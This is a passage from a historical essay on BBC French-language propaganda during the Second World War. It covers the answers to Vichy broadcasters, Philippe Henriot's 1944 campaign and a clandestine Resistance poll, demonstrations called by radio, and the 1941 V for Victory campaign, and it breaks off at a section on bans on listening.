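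The German Service used almost exclusively British newsreaders, because the BBC feared that refugees and known opponents of the Nazis would make the news sound partisan. But nearly every voice on the French Service was French, which helped because its listeners mainly suspected that London spoke only for Britain.

The raid on Dieppe in August 1942 shows how the French Service handled a real defeat. The Allies landed on the French coast and withdrew the same day, with 4,098 men killed, wounded or captured, against 591 on the German side. London's speakers did not deny the failure or dwell on the losses. They argued that the landing had disproved Germany's claim that its coastline was invulnerable, which was a weak argument because the landing had failed. They were more persuasive when they told listeners that the raid was a step towards the main attack. On Radio Vichy, Paul Creyssel, the head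 of Vichy's propaganda services, said that the raid was badly prepared and that the British had used Canadians to spare their own men. The French Service replied that the Allies would one day return for good, but was careful not to suggest when.

Leaving out the date helped manage expectations. A broadcaster who names a date and misses it loses credibility, as the Germans did with their promises of retaliation in 1943.

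### What truthfulness left room for

Courtois distinguishes between the facts in a broadcast, which propagandists on both sides thought should be accurate, and the interpretation, which they adapted to their purpose. By 1944 the Germans were keeping less closely to the facts, as the High Command's claims about the London raids showed. As early as 8 July 1940, a BBC report concluded that the service would have to offer more than straight news to be an effective weapon.

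Part of this was the choice of subjects. In a directive of July 1942, the PWE told the French Service to describe the British people's will to fight at every opportunity, but warned that the French would care about British affairs only so far as these affected their own liberation. So listeners heard about women working on British farms and about the Royal Marines, and also that France was paying Germany 400 million francs a day under the armistice.

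The BBC also sometimes told different audiences different things, though Lean, who worked there, criticised German radio for this kind of inconsistency. In January 1941 a news programme for Britain and the United States presented Pétain as an inspiration to people resisting in occupied France, although the French Service had been telling the French since the previous autumn that Vichy was not France.

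### Dunkirk, Mers el-Kébir and the bombing

Vichy's speakers had two powerful grievances against Britain from the summer of 1940. The first was that Britain, they said, had saved its own army at Dunkirk and left the French to be captured. The second was the Royal Navy's attack on the French fleet at the Algerian naval base of Mers el-Kébir on 3 July. Britain wanted to keep the fleet out of German hands, and the attack killed nearly 1,300 French sailors. In a broadcast on 11 July, Pétain accused Britain of abandoning France and then attacking it without justification.

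Schumann had given London's answer two days earlier. He defended the friendship between Britain and France and turned the charge of desertion against Vichy, which had begged for an armistice and accepted humiliating terms. Other speakers described how the British were welcoming French refugees, and denied that Britain was stopping French soldiers evacuated from Dunkirk from going home. For listeners who were still unconvinced, Oberlé offered a slogan they could accept without forgiving Britain for Mers el-Kébir. He said he would rather see the English in their own country than the Germans in his.

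Vichy's speakers repeated the same charges when British forces attacked Syria in 1941 and Madagascar in 1942, both under Vichy's control. Prefects, the officials who ran the French departments for Vichy, reported little public response. People seemed to trust British and American assurances about Madagascar, and few had much attention to spare for the colonies.

Allied bombing was much harder for London to explain. The Renault works at Boulogne-Billancourt, on the edge of Paris, made lorries for the German army. The Royal Air Force bombed it on 3 March 1942, killing many French workers. All three stations reported the raid accurately, as Courtois points out. Radio Paris treated it as murder, Radio Vichy at first reported it matter-of-factly, and the BBC presented it as a necessity. Schumann described the dead workers as victims of Germany, like the resisters the Germans had shot. Philippe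 Henriot, then a weekly speaker on Radio Vichy, asked why Britain was bombing French factories while German ones were still working.

According to the prefects, most people in the occupied zone accepted London's explanation that spring. The raid may even have helped the BBC, because it showed that Britain was strong enough to destroy a factory outside Paris, and people could learn this without a radio. It was unclear how long people would keep hoping for an Allied victory if the bombing endangered their own houses.

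Speed also mattered in these arguments. From March 1942 the BBC's monitors gave the French team three reports a day on enemy broadcasts. On 22 June, Pierre Laval, the head of Pétain's government, said on the radio that he wished for a German victory, because without it Bolshevism would take hold everywhere. Schumann replied the same evening. Laval's remark did him lasting damage.

### Philippe Henriot's campaign of 1944

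Henriot was a former right-wing member of parliament and a member of the Milice, the paramilitary force that hunted resisters for Vichy. He became Vichy's minister for information and propaganda in January 1944. From then on he spoke on the radio twice a day, and even his opponents thought he was very good at it.

He could make his case without showing that Germany was winning. In the spring of 1944, at the height of the bombing before the Normandy landings, he called all of France a cemetery and asked his audience to consider what they would suffer for liberation. He attacked the armed resisters as terrorists and communists, and mocked the British and Americans for taking so long to arrive. On 26 May he pointed out that the speakers in London were safe abroad while most French people were not. Much of this was true, and the London team, who called the bombing their nightmare, argued among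 themselves about how to answer him.

On 30 April one of the team, Boivin, described the raids as a tragic necessity. Henriot accused the team of shameless hypocrisy on 6 May, and that evening Bourdan mourned the dead but alleged that Henriot was sorry there were not more. On 10 May Henriot told listeners that Dac was a Jew who had fled France and cared nothing for its fate. Dac responded more personally than his colleagues had, saying the next day that his brother had died for France.

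Henriot had an audience. In April Friedrich Grimm, a German adviser in Paris, reported that people who had once listened only to London now listened to Henriot just as regularly. Prefects across the country said that opinion was turning against the Allies because of their bombing, and credited Henriot with making people less fond of Britain, though not less hostile to Germany. Free French agents agreed.

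The Resistance also carried out a secret survey of French opinion, and Grémy (2016) reconstructs how it worked in *Les sondages clandestins de la Résistance*. Max Barioux, a resister who had been in military intelligence, recruited some forty interviewers. They steered ordinary conversations towards a prepared question, so that people did not realise they were being polled, and sent the answers to Paris through couriers or a false letterbox in Lyon. Four of the questions they asked between late April and mid-June 1944 concerned the radio war.

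| Question | People asked | Yes | No | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do Henriot's speeches have an effect on you? | 426 | 10% | 84% | 6% did not listen |
| Are you satisfied with the BBC's broadcasts on the whole? | 423 | 68% | 32% | |
| Do you like Pierre Dac's songs? | 384 | 50% | 34% | 6% undecided, 10% did not listen |
| Do you like Maurice Schumann's speeches? | 354 | 63% | 19% | 18% indifferent |

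The result on Henriot surprised Barioux's team, who had assumed that the speeches were working. About a third of those who answered no said he was talented and often told the truth, but they knew whom he was speaking for. More than a third simply insulted him. The rest said, in strikingly similar words, that he was an excellent speaker who probably persuaded ordinary people but not them.

That last answer is a second-order belief, and if the poll is right it was mostly mistaken. Communication researchers call this pattern the third-person effect. Someone who privately dismissed Henriot but thought the neighbours took him seriously might have expected fewer of them to shelter a resister, and so decided not to do it either. Barioux did not ask about this, so nobody knows how often it happened.

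The poll has serious weaknesses. The first report lists 21 interviewers, among them a surgeon-dentist, an architect and a hotelier, and Grémy infers that they mostly questioned people they already knew. They worked in the southern half of France and the Paris region. The team allowed for an error of about 10 per cent. Grémy also stresses in an earlier article, *Les sondages d'opinion clandestins dans la France occupée* (2009), how wary people had become of anyone who asked about politics, in a country close to civil war. A person who admired Henriot had good reason to hide it from an acquaintance who might be in the Resistance. Kuran's point about people hiding their preferences applies to such conversations as much as to those with a policeman.

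Still, the 84 per cent figure is far from what the prefects implied, though the two can be partly reconciled. People whose street the Allies had just bombed might well have thought less of them even without Henriot's broadcasts, and prefects who saw opinion sour while he was on the air could not separate his effect from that of the bombing. They may also have shared the common assumption that he was persuading other people. Barioux's interviewers found nobody whom Henriot had turned from a Resistance sympathiser into a collaborator.

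On 28 June 1944 a group of resisters killed Henriot in his official flat in Paris. Luneau calls it an execution, while Grémy describes an attempted kidnapping that went wrong. The next day the Milice carried out reprisals at Rillieux-la-Pape, near Lyon. Less than four weeks before the killing, Barioux had concluded in a report that Henriot's speeches had no effect. He sent his reports to the heads of the Resistance movements, but there is no sign that the men who went to the flat had seen this one.

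### Calling people into the street

In May 1941 a listener in the occupied zone wrote to ask London what more people could do, since they had already chalked walls and handed out leaflets. By then de Gaulle had begun using the BBC to call demonstrations. In an early attempt in November 1940, London asked Parisians to mark the anniversary of the 1918 armistice by laying flowers at two monuments, according to Chemins de mémoire's *le 11 novembre 1940*.

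A broadcaster in London could not see its audience. If it asked people to do something at a fixed time, the response gave it a rough idea of how many had heard the call, directly or from a neighbour, and were willing to take the risk. In Granovetter's terms, the broadcast also told everyone when and where to look, so they did not have to arrange it among themselves, and each person could then see whether enough others had come.

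How much anyone learned from such an appeal depended on what it asked people to do. De Gaulle asked the French to stay off the streets for an hour on 1 January 1941, from two o'clock in the unoccupied zone and from three in the occupied zone. This was very safe, because the police could hardly arrest people for staying at home. But streets are quiet on a winter holiday anyway, so empty streets were poor evidence that anybody had obeyed. There is no reliable count of those who took part, and it is hard to see how anyone could have made one.

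In his next call, which was riskier and more informative, de Gaulle asked people to stand silently on the public promenades between three and four in the afternoon on 11 May 1941, the feast of Joan of Arc. The City of Paris' *Paris 1940-1944 The daily routine of Parisians under the Occupation* describes a crowd in the Place des Pyramides shouting for de Gaulle and Churchill instead, and reproduces a note written at a quarter to four about a German officer who drew his revolver after people booed him. The city calls the day highly successful but gives no turnout. For 14 July that year, Luneau cites an estimate of 26,000 people at the Arc de Triomphe.

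For 1 May 1942 de Gaulle returned to a more cautious form of protest, asking people to demonstrate silently and individually in front of town halls and statues of the Republic. Pôle Jean Moulin's *MESSAGE POUR LA JOURNEE NATIONALE DE LA RESISTANCE 2022* (2022) quotes his appeal. The overall turnout for this demonstration is not known either. Someone standing alone outside a town hall might only be waiting for a friend, which protects demonstrators but makes a crowd of them harder to recognise.

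The demonstrations of 14 July 1942, in the unoccupied zone, were much larger. The evening before, de Gaulle asked people to hang out flags, wear the national colours and sing the "Marseillaise". The Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Discours du général de Gaulle à la BBC, 13 juillet 1942* says he wanted this to show that France still existed and that a national rising would come. He was careful to put the rising off until the Germans were weakening and the Allies had arrived, avoiding the kind of premature call that British officials had rejected in 1940.

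The Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Manifestation patriotique à Marseille le 14 juillet 1942* explains that the Resistance and the BBC told people in Marseille to stroll along the main avenues until the appointed moment. Strolling was not illegal, and people could judge the numbers and go home if too few had come. Those with high thresholds, who would join only if many others did, could therefore see the turnout before committing themselves.

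It also made the crowd very hard to count. Luneau gives 100,000 people for Marseille, 150,000 for Lyon and 30,000 for Toulouse, with demonstrations in 71 towns and cities. The Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Rapport du préfet de la région de Marseille, 16 juillet 1942* gives far lower figures, with 15,000 to 20,000 onlookers, 1,500 to 2,000 sympathisers and a core of determined demonstrators near the starting point about three-quarters of an hour before the appointed time. More people may have come later, and officials had a motive to play the event down, just as the Free French had one to exaggerate it. But much of the gap probably depends on whether one counts the onlookers, some of whom did not know themselves whether they were watching or taking part.

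One of them was a railway employee whom the police arrested near the Canebière, the city's main street. He told them that he had seen people singing the "Marseillaise", had heard them shouting for de Gaulle and against Laval, and had joined in without meaning any harm. He was trying to get out of trouble, so he had reason to make it sound unplanned, but his account is just what a threshold model predicts. The Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *La manifestation du 14 juillet 1942 à Avignon* reports that in Avignon an organised core of about a hundred young people drew in a much more mixed crowd, including people coming out of the cinemas. The head of a pro-Vichy militia denounced the lies of the British radio through loudspeakers from a café balcony, and the crowd answered with the "Marseillaise".

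The Marseille prefect attributed much of the turnout to the radio and to leaflets that had been circulating since 10 July, but he also mentioned food shortages, the militia's behaviour and the dispatch of French workers to Germany. The crowd there demanded bread without ration tickets as well as the overthrow of Laval. So London could not treat the turnout as a measure of its influence.

The police arrested more than a hundred people in Marseille that day. Over the following days they detained many resisters, including some they had first noticed in the crowd. Members of a collaborationist party fired on demonstrators outside the party's headquarters, killing two women, Émilienne Trouillard and Louise Krebs, and wounding six men.

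People in other towns had to rely on reports. Crowd figures were reported as far away as New Zealand, where a newspaper item, *Big Bastille Day Demonstration At Lyons* (Papers Past), described 100,000 patriots marching through Lyon. Unlike people in Lyon, people in Lille could not check such a figure against what they had seen, and it might affect their willingness to act whether or not it was right.

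### The audience and its letters

Nobody knows how many people in France listened to the BBC, as Luneau says in Mediapart's *WWII letters from occupied France show morale-boosting role of BBC*. Even the number of radios is uncertain. Luneau puts it at 6.5 million in September 1939, and Briggs at about 4.2 million the year before. One estimate, supposedly from Vichy statistics, has three million French sets tuned to London at the start of 1942, but its origin is unknown.

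Vichy's officials thought the audience was large and growing from October 1940, and both the Germans and Vichy banned listening, which suggests that they took it seriously. In Barioux's poll only 4 to 5 per cent of people said that they did not listen to London, some because they had no suitable set and others because they were afraid of the neighbours. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the audience, but it shares the weaknesses of the poll's other results, and resisters' acquaintances were probably keener listeners than most. Since only 6 per cent said that they did not listen to Henriot, most of the sample must have heard both sides.

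Nearly a third of them were dissatisfied with London in May 1944, when everyone was waiting for the landings. They complained of too much talk and irritatingly obvious propaganda, and many approved only of the news. Schumann pleased 80 per cent of resisters but only 17 per cent of people whom the interviewers classed as neutral, who were presumably the people he most needed to reach.

More than a thousand letters sent to the BBC between July 1940 and August 1944 survive in its archives, and at one point about a hundred were arriving each month. People in the occupied zone had no legal way to send them, and censors opened mail in the unoccupied zone. The Gestapo deported some of the writers who were caught. A woman in Béziers thanked her "dear English friends" for the comfort they gave. Others complained that Britain was doing too little or that de Gaulle was dividing France. One letter, in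 a childish hand, asked the British to come quickly because the family was dying of hunger.

The letters are limited as evidence about the French public. People who risked prison to write to a radio station cared about it far more than the average listener, and the only letters that survive are those that escaped the censors and that somebody in London kept. The letters are also mostly about what people hoped for, and we cannot tell from a desperate plea for rescue how likely the writer thought rescue was.

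The BBC still made good use of the letters. From January 1941 the team read letters from France on air in a weekly series, *Courrier de France*. A listener who thought nobody else in the district felt as they did could hear that a stranger in Normandy felt the same way. Radio Paris and Radio Vichy told their audiences that the letters were invented. Oberlé and Cecilia Reeves, a British producer in the French Service, insisted that they were real, and the surviving boxes of letters support them.

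The series ended in February 1943, after the Germans occupied the south and cut off the post. The BBC replaced it with letters from Britons to French friends, and its own staff, including Reeves, wrote some of them.

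## The V for Victory campaign of 1941–42

Listeners to *Courrier de France* had to trust the BBC that the stranger in Normandy existed, but anyone who saw a mark on the wall across the street could tell that somebody nearby had made it. On 14 January 1941 Victor de Laveleye, who ran Radio Belgique, the BBC's French-language programme for Belgium, suggested that Belgians use the letter V as their mark. By the summer the BBC was addressing the people who chalked it as members of a secret army, and it continued to do so until May 1942.

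De Laveleye was a former justice minister and Olympic tennis player. According to the National WWII Museum's *V for Victory*, he thought of the sign in a London hotel's shelter during an air raid, while he and two companions were trying to come up with rallying signs. He chose V because it begins the French word for victory, *victoire*, and the Flemish word for freedom, *vrijheid*. Focus on Belgium (2017) quotes him telling Belgians that victory would give them freedom, and that Walloons and Flemings were now walking hand in hand. He also reasoned that the German occupiers would see the same sign repeated endlessly, as World War II Today's *'V for Victory' spreads across Europe* (2021) notes.

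Belgians took up the V quickly. Supporters of Britain altered the posters of the VNV, a pro-German Flemish party, to read VVV. On 22 January the BBC received a letter from someone in a French Channel port who had seen little Vs on all sides and explained that people there listened to Radio Belgique as well as to the French broadcasts. The BBC had not planned for this, and admitted in its yearly handbook (BBC, 1942) that it had dropped the idea for a time and resumed it in March, once it knew that the sign was spreading. The French Service devoted a programme to the V on 22 March, and a Dutch programme followed on 9 April.

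### What a passer-by learned from a chalked V

A V takes only two strokes of chalk, so a patrol had less time to catch someone writing it than someone writing RAF, for the Royal Air Force, as people had done before. The mark also stayed after the writer had gone, which was usually before anyone else saw it. In Granovetter's terms, someone with a threshold of three, who would act only after three others had acted, could see three Vs on the way to work without speaking to anyone or admitting to looking for them.

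This worked only if everyone read the mark the same way, and the radio helped make sure they did. Before the V there had been scores of signs, such as paper clips in buttonholes and "Vive de Gaulle" on walls, and Lean thought they made a rather confused impression together. A paper clip might have meant nothing. After the broadcasts, people who saw a V knew what it meant and could assume that most of their neighbours did too.

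But a few people could make many marks, so it was easy to overestimate how many people were behind them. Carr (2021), in *The Guernsey Police and the V-for-victory campaign*, describes how islanders joined in on Guernsey, one of the German-occupied British Channel Islands. At least five of the island's policemen took part. One of them, Kingston George Bailey, wrote in his memoirs that they had spent a whole night in July 1941 putting Vs all over the island, where Germans would be most likely to see them.

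Not everyone who chalked a V was ready to do more. The Germans on Guernsey questioned a group of schoolboys about Vs in their parish, gave them sweets and let them off with a warning. Briggs reports that people in Britain, where chalking a V carried no risk, put as many on the walls as the French did, so some of the appeal must have been that it was fun.

Punishment made the sign more informative. On 1 April 1941 Radio Paris announced that people who wrote on the walls of Paris would go before the magistrates. In Jersey, the largest of the Channel Islands, somebody painted Vs around one district of the main town on the night of 28 June. Colin Isherwood, who writes about the island's occupation, says the Germans took away the whole district's radios and made local men stand guard all night. Two young women had painted the Vs, and they served nine months in prison in France. Islanders who saw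 a new V after that knew that somebody had thought it worth the risk. But they also knew that the whole street might be punished for it, which gave the neighbours a reason to stop or report whoever was painting.

Informers were probably the greatest danger. Three Guernsey residents went to prison for offences involving the V, one of them in Munich for making V badges. Carr found that informers had reported all three.

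A chalked V was poor evidence of who people thought would win, because someone who wanted Britain to win had good reason to chalk one even if they expected Germany to win. A passer-by could safely conclude only that somebody nearby disliked the occupation enough to take a risk, though that was useful to know in an occupied country.

### Colonel Britton

Douglas Ritchie, the 36-year-old assistant to the BBC's European news editor, Noel Newsome, turned the letter into a campaign. In January 1941 he had argued that the BBC should mobilise an "underground army" in Europe, and tell the Germans about it "in the hope of making their flesh creep". On 4 May he circulated a bolder paper, *Broadcasting as a New Weapon of War*, in which he wrote that when the government gave the word, the BBC would "cause riots and destruction in every city in Europe".

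A committee chaired by Ritchie, later known as the V Committee, first met on 26 May. Its members wanted listeners to feel that they belonged to a great army. They also meant to give this army instructions that would raise its morale, lower that of the German garrisons and damage the German economy. Everyone present worked for the BBC except one man from the Ministry of Economic Warfare, and Ritchie complained that he was interested only in the economic side.

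Just after 11 p.m. on 6 June, Ritchie gave his first four-minute talk as "Colonel Britton". He spoke in English, partly because it was his own language and partly because Newsome had more control over the English programmes than over the others. Other broadcasters repeated his messages in their own languages, although Time told its American readers in July that the colonel spoke seven languages himself. The New Zealand Press Association described the arrangement in *Colonel Britton*, a report from June 1945, when the BBC revealed who he was.

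Ritchie's colleagues doubted that many people could follow the English version. They estimated that 9 per cent of the Dutch, 8 per cent of Norwegians and 1.5 per cent of the French spoke English. Lean thought that more than a tenth of the Dutch listened to the BBC in English, which is inconsistent with the 9 per cent estimate unless some of those listeners did not understand the language.

From 28 June the BBC's European Service played the Morse code for V on drums between programmes. The code is three dots and a dash, which is also the rhythm of the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Broadcasters suggested that teachers could clap it to call a class to order and blacksmiths could hammer it on their anvils. Ken Lewis, a clerk for the Guernsey authorities, wrote that everybody on the island was giving the V-knock. A knock left even less evidence than a chalked V, but it reached only people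 within earshot.

Ritchie's committee also wanted to call a demonstration in Paris on 14 July. The Ministry of Information, de Gaulle and some of the other Allied governments in London objected, and Ritchie had to cancel it. He chose 20 July instead and extended the plan to the whole of Europe. A Dutch collaborationist newspaper made fun of the BBC for announcing a great event and then putting it off for a week. (Judging by Luneau's figure for the Arc de Triomphe, many Parisians came out on the 14th anyway.)

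As Big Ben finished striking midnight on 20 July, Colonel Britton announced that the V army was mobilising. He read a message from Churchill, who called the V sign "a portent of the fate awaiting the Nazi tyranny" and said Europe would be free as long as its people refused to collaborate. This was Churchill's first endorsement of the V. The Auckland Star's *Silent Warfare* (1941) carried much of the rest of the talk. Britton told his listeners that within minutes there would be millions of new Vs on walls, doors and pavements, and that they might hear distant bugles or a train whistle sounding the rhythm. He promised that the V army would leave the Germans powerless when the moment came, but told them to wait for the word.

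The mobilisation amounted to asking people to do what many of them were already doing, but all at once and in the belief that millions of others were doing it too. This was quite a safe request. If anyone could have counted the new Vs the next morning, the BBC would also have had some idea of how many people were following Britton, but by then the Germans were putting up Vs too.

### The German V

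On 16 July German radio broadcast a concert that included the whole of Beethoven's Fifth, and several stations in occupied countries added its opening bars to their station signals. The next day Hans Fritzsche, a leading German radio commentator, claimed the letter V for *Viktoria*, which he called the old German victory cry, though Time pointed out that the usual German word is *Sieg*. A thirty-foot banner on the royal palace in Amsterdam proclaimed that Germany was winning for Europe on all fronts. The Germans also hung a huge V on the Eiffel Tower and renamed one of Prague's main streets Victoria Street.

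Lean thought that Ritchie's talk of mobilisation had alarmed the German Propaganda Ministry into adopting the V sign. Briggs attributes the decision to the sign's already spreading. The timing fits either explanation.

The Germans never settled on a story about where their V had come from. On 20 July Radio Paris said it began with a tank driver who had painted the letter on his vehicle and surrounded it with laurels. Two days later a speaker on German home radio accused Duff Cooper, until that week the British Minister of Information, of trying to steal it. Before the end of July, Radio Bremen told its English listeners that the English had started the V business, just as they had started the war. In Norway, a day after Fritzsche had claimed the letter for Germany, the collaborationist propaganda minister, Gudbrand Lunde, denounced people who scribbled Vs. One rumour even held that a clergyman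 in Guernsey had suggested the German V by telling the Germans that if they disliked other people's Vs, they should put up some themselves.

Time magazine decided within days that Goebbels had made a mistake, because the Germans could no longer ban the V while urging people to use it. The BBC's handbook also called the move a propaganda blunder in most of the occupied countries. Lean, who worked for the BBC, knew that most people thought the trick a farce, but he considered it intelligent because the BBC had spent months attaching feelings to the letter and the Germans, however clumsily, were now attaching the opposite ones.

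Some evidence supports Time's view. A court in Warsaw acquitted a man who had pasted a V on a stranger's case, apparently because it could hardly convict him for displaying an official German emblem. But this protection also made the V less informative, because passers-by learn very little from a sign that people can put up without risk and that supporters of the occupation put up too. Someone who sees twenty identical Vs in a street cannot tell whether opponents made two of them or eighteen.

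How much the German use of the V mattered depended on whether people could tell German Vs from the resistance's. Nobody would have mistaken the banner in Amsterdam for the resistance's work. Like the relays of Hitler's speeches, it mainly showed who controlled the building. Plain chalk marks were harder to attribute, so people began adding to them. Norwegians wrote H7 beside their Vs, for their exiled king, Haakon VII, and people elsewhere wrote RAF. In the Netherlands, opponents of the Germans wore white Vs and supporters wore orange ones. The added H7 or RAF made a chalked V's meaning clear again, but it took longer to write, and the writer could no longer claim to be cheering for Germany.

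On balance, Lean seems to have been closer to the truth. Isherwood reports that the German V deterred many people in Jersey from making their own, which no longer offended the Germans in the same way, though others carried on. Briggs thought the Germans had neutralised the sign after some weeks of confusion. McMaster University Library's *World War, 1939-1945, Underground Resistance Collection* dates the end of the campaign in Belgium to the Germans' adoption of the letter, though its account is shaky, since it credits Churchill with introducing the V. The German tactic worked less well in unoccupied France, where there were no Germans to cover the walls with Vs and the sign still obviously meant support for Britain.

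### The argument in London

Ritchie told Lean that the problem with his job was having to press "the brake and the accelerator at the same time". He had to keep people excited enough to feel like soldiers but stop them from starting to fight. No Allied army could come to their aid in 1941, and the officers who would have to plan a landing knew that it would not be possible for a long time. Calling people out too soon could get them killed, as officials had warned in 1940.

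Ritchie did have a case. Letters from occupied Europe were full of loneliness and helplessness. One writer in unoccupied France told the BBC in May 1941 that many people talked of revolt but had no weapons, only chalk. Lean believed that the campaign broke this isolation and gave people something to do. To act at the same moment, people in a dozen countries also needed somebody to tell them when, and in 1941 only a radio station could do that.

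Some of the best objections came from inside the BBC. On 7 May Elizabeth Barker of the European Service told Ritchie that methods of resistance varied greatly between countries. She suggested starting with separate "exercises" that suited each nation, then telling each about the others. She thought that if the BBC tried to rush a European consciousness, it would fail or produce something artificial. Her plan fits the threshold argument better than Ritchie's did. A worker in Oslo deciding whether to strike needs to know what the rest of the factory will do, and Vs in Belgrade, however encouraging, will not protect him from the Norwegian police. Darsie Gillie, who ran the French Service, worried that Britton's messages to Europe as a whole would not suit the mood of France.

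Other objections concerned secrecy. The Special Operations Executive had begun dropping saboteurs into Europe but did not tell Ritchie its plans, so he was urging people to harm the German war effort while knowing little or nothing about what British agents nearby were trying to do. Ivone Kirkpatrick, who advised the BBC on foreign affairs and later became head of the European Service, liked Newsome's and Ritchie's ideas, but he saw intelligence that they did not, and he knew that propaganda not coordinated with the saboteurs could do more harm than good. Rex Leeper, one of the government's senior propaganda officials, wanted the BBC to stop acting on its own.

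David Boyle's *The V campaign* (2016) gives a less respectable reason. Some people in the British establishment were nervous about asking factory workers to go slow, in case militant railway workers in Britain got the same idea. Boyle admires Ritchie and has written a book about the campaign, but the worry is plausible because the government needed British trains to run. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, still supported the go-slow on the air in September.

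In public, ministers were friendly but vague about the campaign. When an MP asked on 22 July 1941 whether Colonel Britton had full authority to make it a success, Ernest Thurtle of the Ministry of Information could not say. He called the V "a sort of 'Lift up your heart' signal to the oppressed peoples of Europe" (Hansard, 1941), a much milder aim than riots in every city. In August, official guidance on broadcasting to Denmark and other countries was that London should not appeal for sabotage and should be discreet in reporting any that took place.

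Ritchie's suggestions were fairly gentle. He asked workers to lose their tools, send letters to the wrong address and make unnecessary telephone calls. His committee encouraged people to crowd the trains by travelling more, and to misuse official forms. He launched the go-slow on 22 August with the tortoise music from Saint-Saëns's *Carnival of the Animals*, and 15 September was to be "Tortoise Day". A clerk could do most of this alone and call it a mistake. But colleagues would not have known it was deliberate either, so it could not show others that resistance was growing, as a chalked V could.

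When the PWE took charge of propaganda that autumn, it replaced Ritchie's committee with its own. The V Committee last met on 1 October. In December Ritchie complained to Kirkpatrick that the PWE's regional directors had done their best to kill the campaign while saying they had no wish to, and Briggs thinks he was largely right. Others could still be less cautious than Ritchie. Early in 1942 Sir Stafford Cripps, who had recently returned from serving as British ambassador in Moscow, told Britton's listeners to strike now, silently and swiftly, "again and again", although the Allies were losing badly and no landing was near.

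Ritchie, broadcasting as Colonel Britton, signed off in May 1942, telling his audience that he would not speak again until the moment came for a particular line of action. Lean, writing in 1943, assumed that the dilemma had persuaded Ritchie to hold back. Briggs, who had seen the BBC's files and Ritchie's own papers, found that the PWE had ordered him off the air. Robert Bruce Lockhart, who chaired the PWE's committee, wrote to congratulate Ritchie on capturing the imagination of the whole world. In March 1943 an MP was still asking whether the talks were going out to France, and Brendan Bracken, the Minister of Information, replied that they had stopped some ten months earlier (Hansard, 1943).

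### Coins, slow work and reprisals

Much of the campaign's fame came from outside occupied Europe. The BBC gave Britton's scripts to the newspapers, and more than six hundred people in Britain wrote in with ideas such as V-shaped brooches and earrings. In July 1941, a newspaper in neutral Stockholm reported that the campaign had had "rather a mild effect except that everybody is talking about it".

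The most concrete reported effect was a shortage of coins. British broadcasters had asked listeners to hoard nickel and copper, which German industry needed. A Parisian wrote to the BBC that Montparnasse underground station had no nickel change, and asked London to make clear that people should hide every kind of nickel coin. In Norway a newspaper reported within a month that krone and fifty-øre pieces had totally disappeared. The Parisian clearly wanted the BBC to succeed, but a newspaper under German control had no reason to flatter it, so the coins probably did vanish. However, people often hoard metal coins in wartime because they don't trust paper money, and neither report shows how much of the hoarding was due to the radio. When similar news came from Copenhagen, the BBC's own analysts wrote only that the Danes were "perhaps" acting on its advice.

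There is even less evidence about slow work. A worker dawdling for the Allies is hard to distinguish from one who is hungry or tired, and a worker who obeyed Britton would have taken care to look like the others. BBC analysts could not decide whether the acts of resistance in the Czech lands in October 1941 were spontaneous, the work of local leaders or a response to broadcasts from London or Moscow.

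Both sides sometimes attributed sabotage and unrest to London. In August 1941 the foreign ministry of Croatia, a state allied with Germany, blamed the BBC for disturbances at a concentration camp. The BBC's analysts concluded that the V campaign had "a most serious influence" there. This is weaker evidence than agreement between enemies usually is, because each had a motive to exaggerate. The Croatian government would rather blame foreigners than admit that its own people were rebelling, and the BBC wanted credit. Briggs found the BBC's conclusion unsubstantiated and thought its analysts had little understanding of the rival resistance movements in Yugoslavia.

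The timing makes it harder still to isolate the campaign's effects. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, sixteen days after Britton's first talk and four weeks before his mobilisation. Communists across Europe, many of whom had held back until then, joined the resistance and often tried to lead it. Sabotage increased that summer and autumn, but it probably would have done so without the V campaign. In the Netherlands, open expressions of anti-German feeling were rarer after the Germans crushed the strike of February 1941 than in the ten months before it, even though the period after the strike included the height of the V campaign. Briggs concluded that the invasion of the Soviet Union pushes the V campaign into the margin of history.

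Lean claimed that the campaign had demonstrably undermined German morale, but he gave little evidence. In Jersey the Germans were annoyed enough to offer £25 for information about people who put up Vs. Some garrisons kept their troops in barracks on 14 July. The BBC took this as a sign of success, though it might only have been a precaution on the French national holiday. Briggs thought that British analysts consistently overestimated how much their propaganda disturbed the Germans that year.

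The number of people the Germans punished over the V is also unknown. Time reported that they had arrested 6,000 in France for distributing paper Vs. In April, the newspaper *Le Petit Parisien* had reported that the authorities had sent 6,200 notices making landlords, concierges and others responsible for what people wrote on their walls. The figures are so close that Time's may be a garbled report of the notices. An American correspondent reported in March that the Germans had severely punished the town of Moulins for its inscriptions. These reports don't show whether anyone died because of the campaign. Lean noted that executions multiplied during Britton's year on the air, and that some resisters had always ignored his advice to be careful.

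The Guernsey policemen are perhaps the best evidence that the talks changed what people did, because they named Britton as their reason. Jack Harper wrote that he had felt Britton was talking to them and inciting them to action. Bailey wrote that they had considered themselves part of the V army. In 1942 the Germans caught the policemen taking food from German stores to give to hungry islanders, which Britton's scripts had also encouraged. Harper, Bailey and three colleagues who had put up Vs passed through a total of 38 prisons and camps.

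Harper and Bailey wrote their accounts after a court had convicted the policemen of stealing from civilian stores, a charge that Carr believes the Germans arranged to disgrace them. They had a strong reason to present their actions as resistance. Still, islanders' diaries from the time confirm that the broadcasts caused great excitement in Guernsey. Carr found no evidence in the archives that anyone in London had thought of recruiting the Channel Islanders.

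## Bans on listening, confiscated sets and jamming

The Guernsey policemen could listen to Colonel Britton in the summer of 1941 because islanders had got back the radios the Germans confiscated the previous November. In June 1942 the Germans ordered people throughout the Channel Islands to give up their sets, according to The Island Wiki's *Radio use during the German Occupation*.

An occupier who wanted to keep people from hearing London could forbid them to listen, take away their radios, or jam the broadcasts by transmitting noise on the same frequency. The first two varied a good deal from place to place:

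| Place | Listening to London | Household radios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Illegal from 1 September 1939 | Most people kept them |
| Poland | Illegal | Taken from Poles in the first winter of the occupation |
| Czech lands | Illegal | Kept, but without short-wave parts |
| Norway | Illegal, with a death penalty from October 1942 | Taken in August and September 1941 |
| Netherlands | Illegal | Taken from May 1943 |
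| France, occupied zone | Illegal from 30 June 1940 | Most people kept them |
| France, unoccupied zone | Illegal in public from 28 October 1940, and at home a year later | Most people kept them |
| Italy | Two months' jail and a 1,000-lire fine in 1941 | Taken from offenders |
| Denmark | Legal | Kept |

### Laws and penalties

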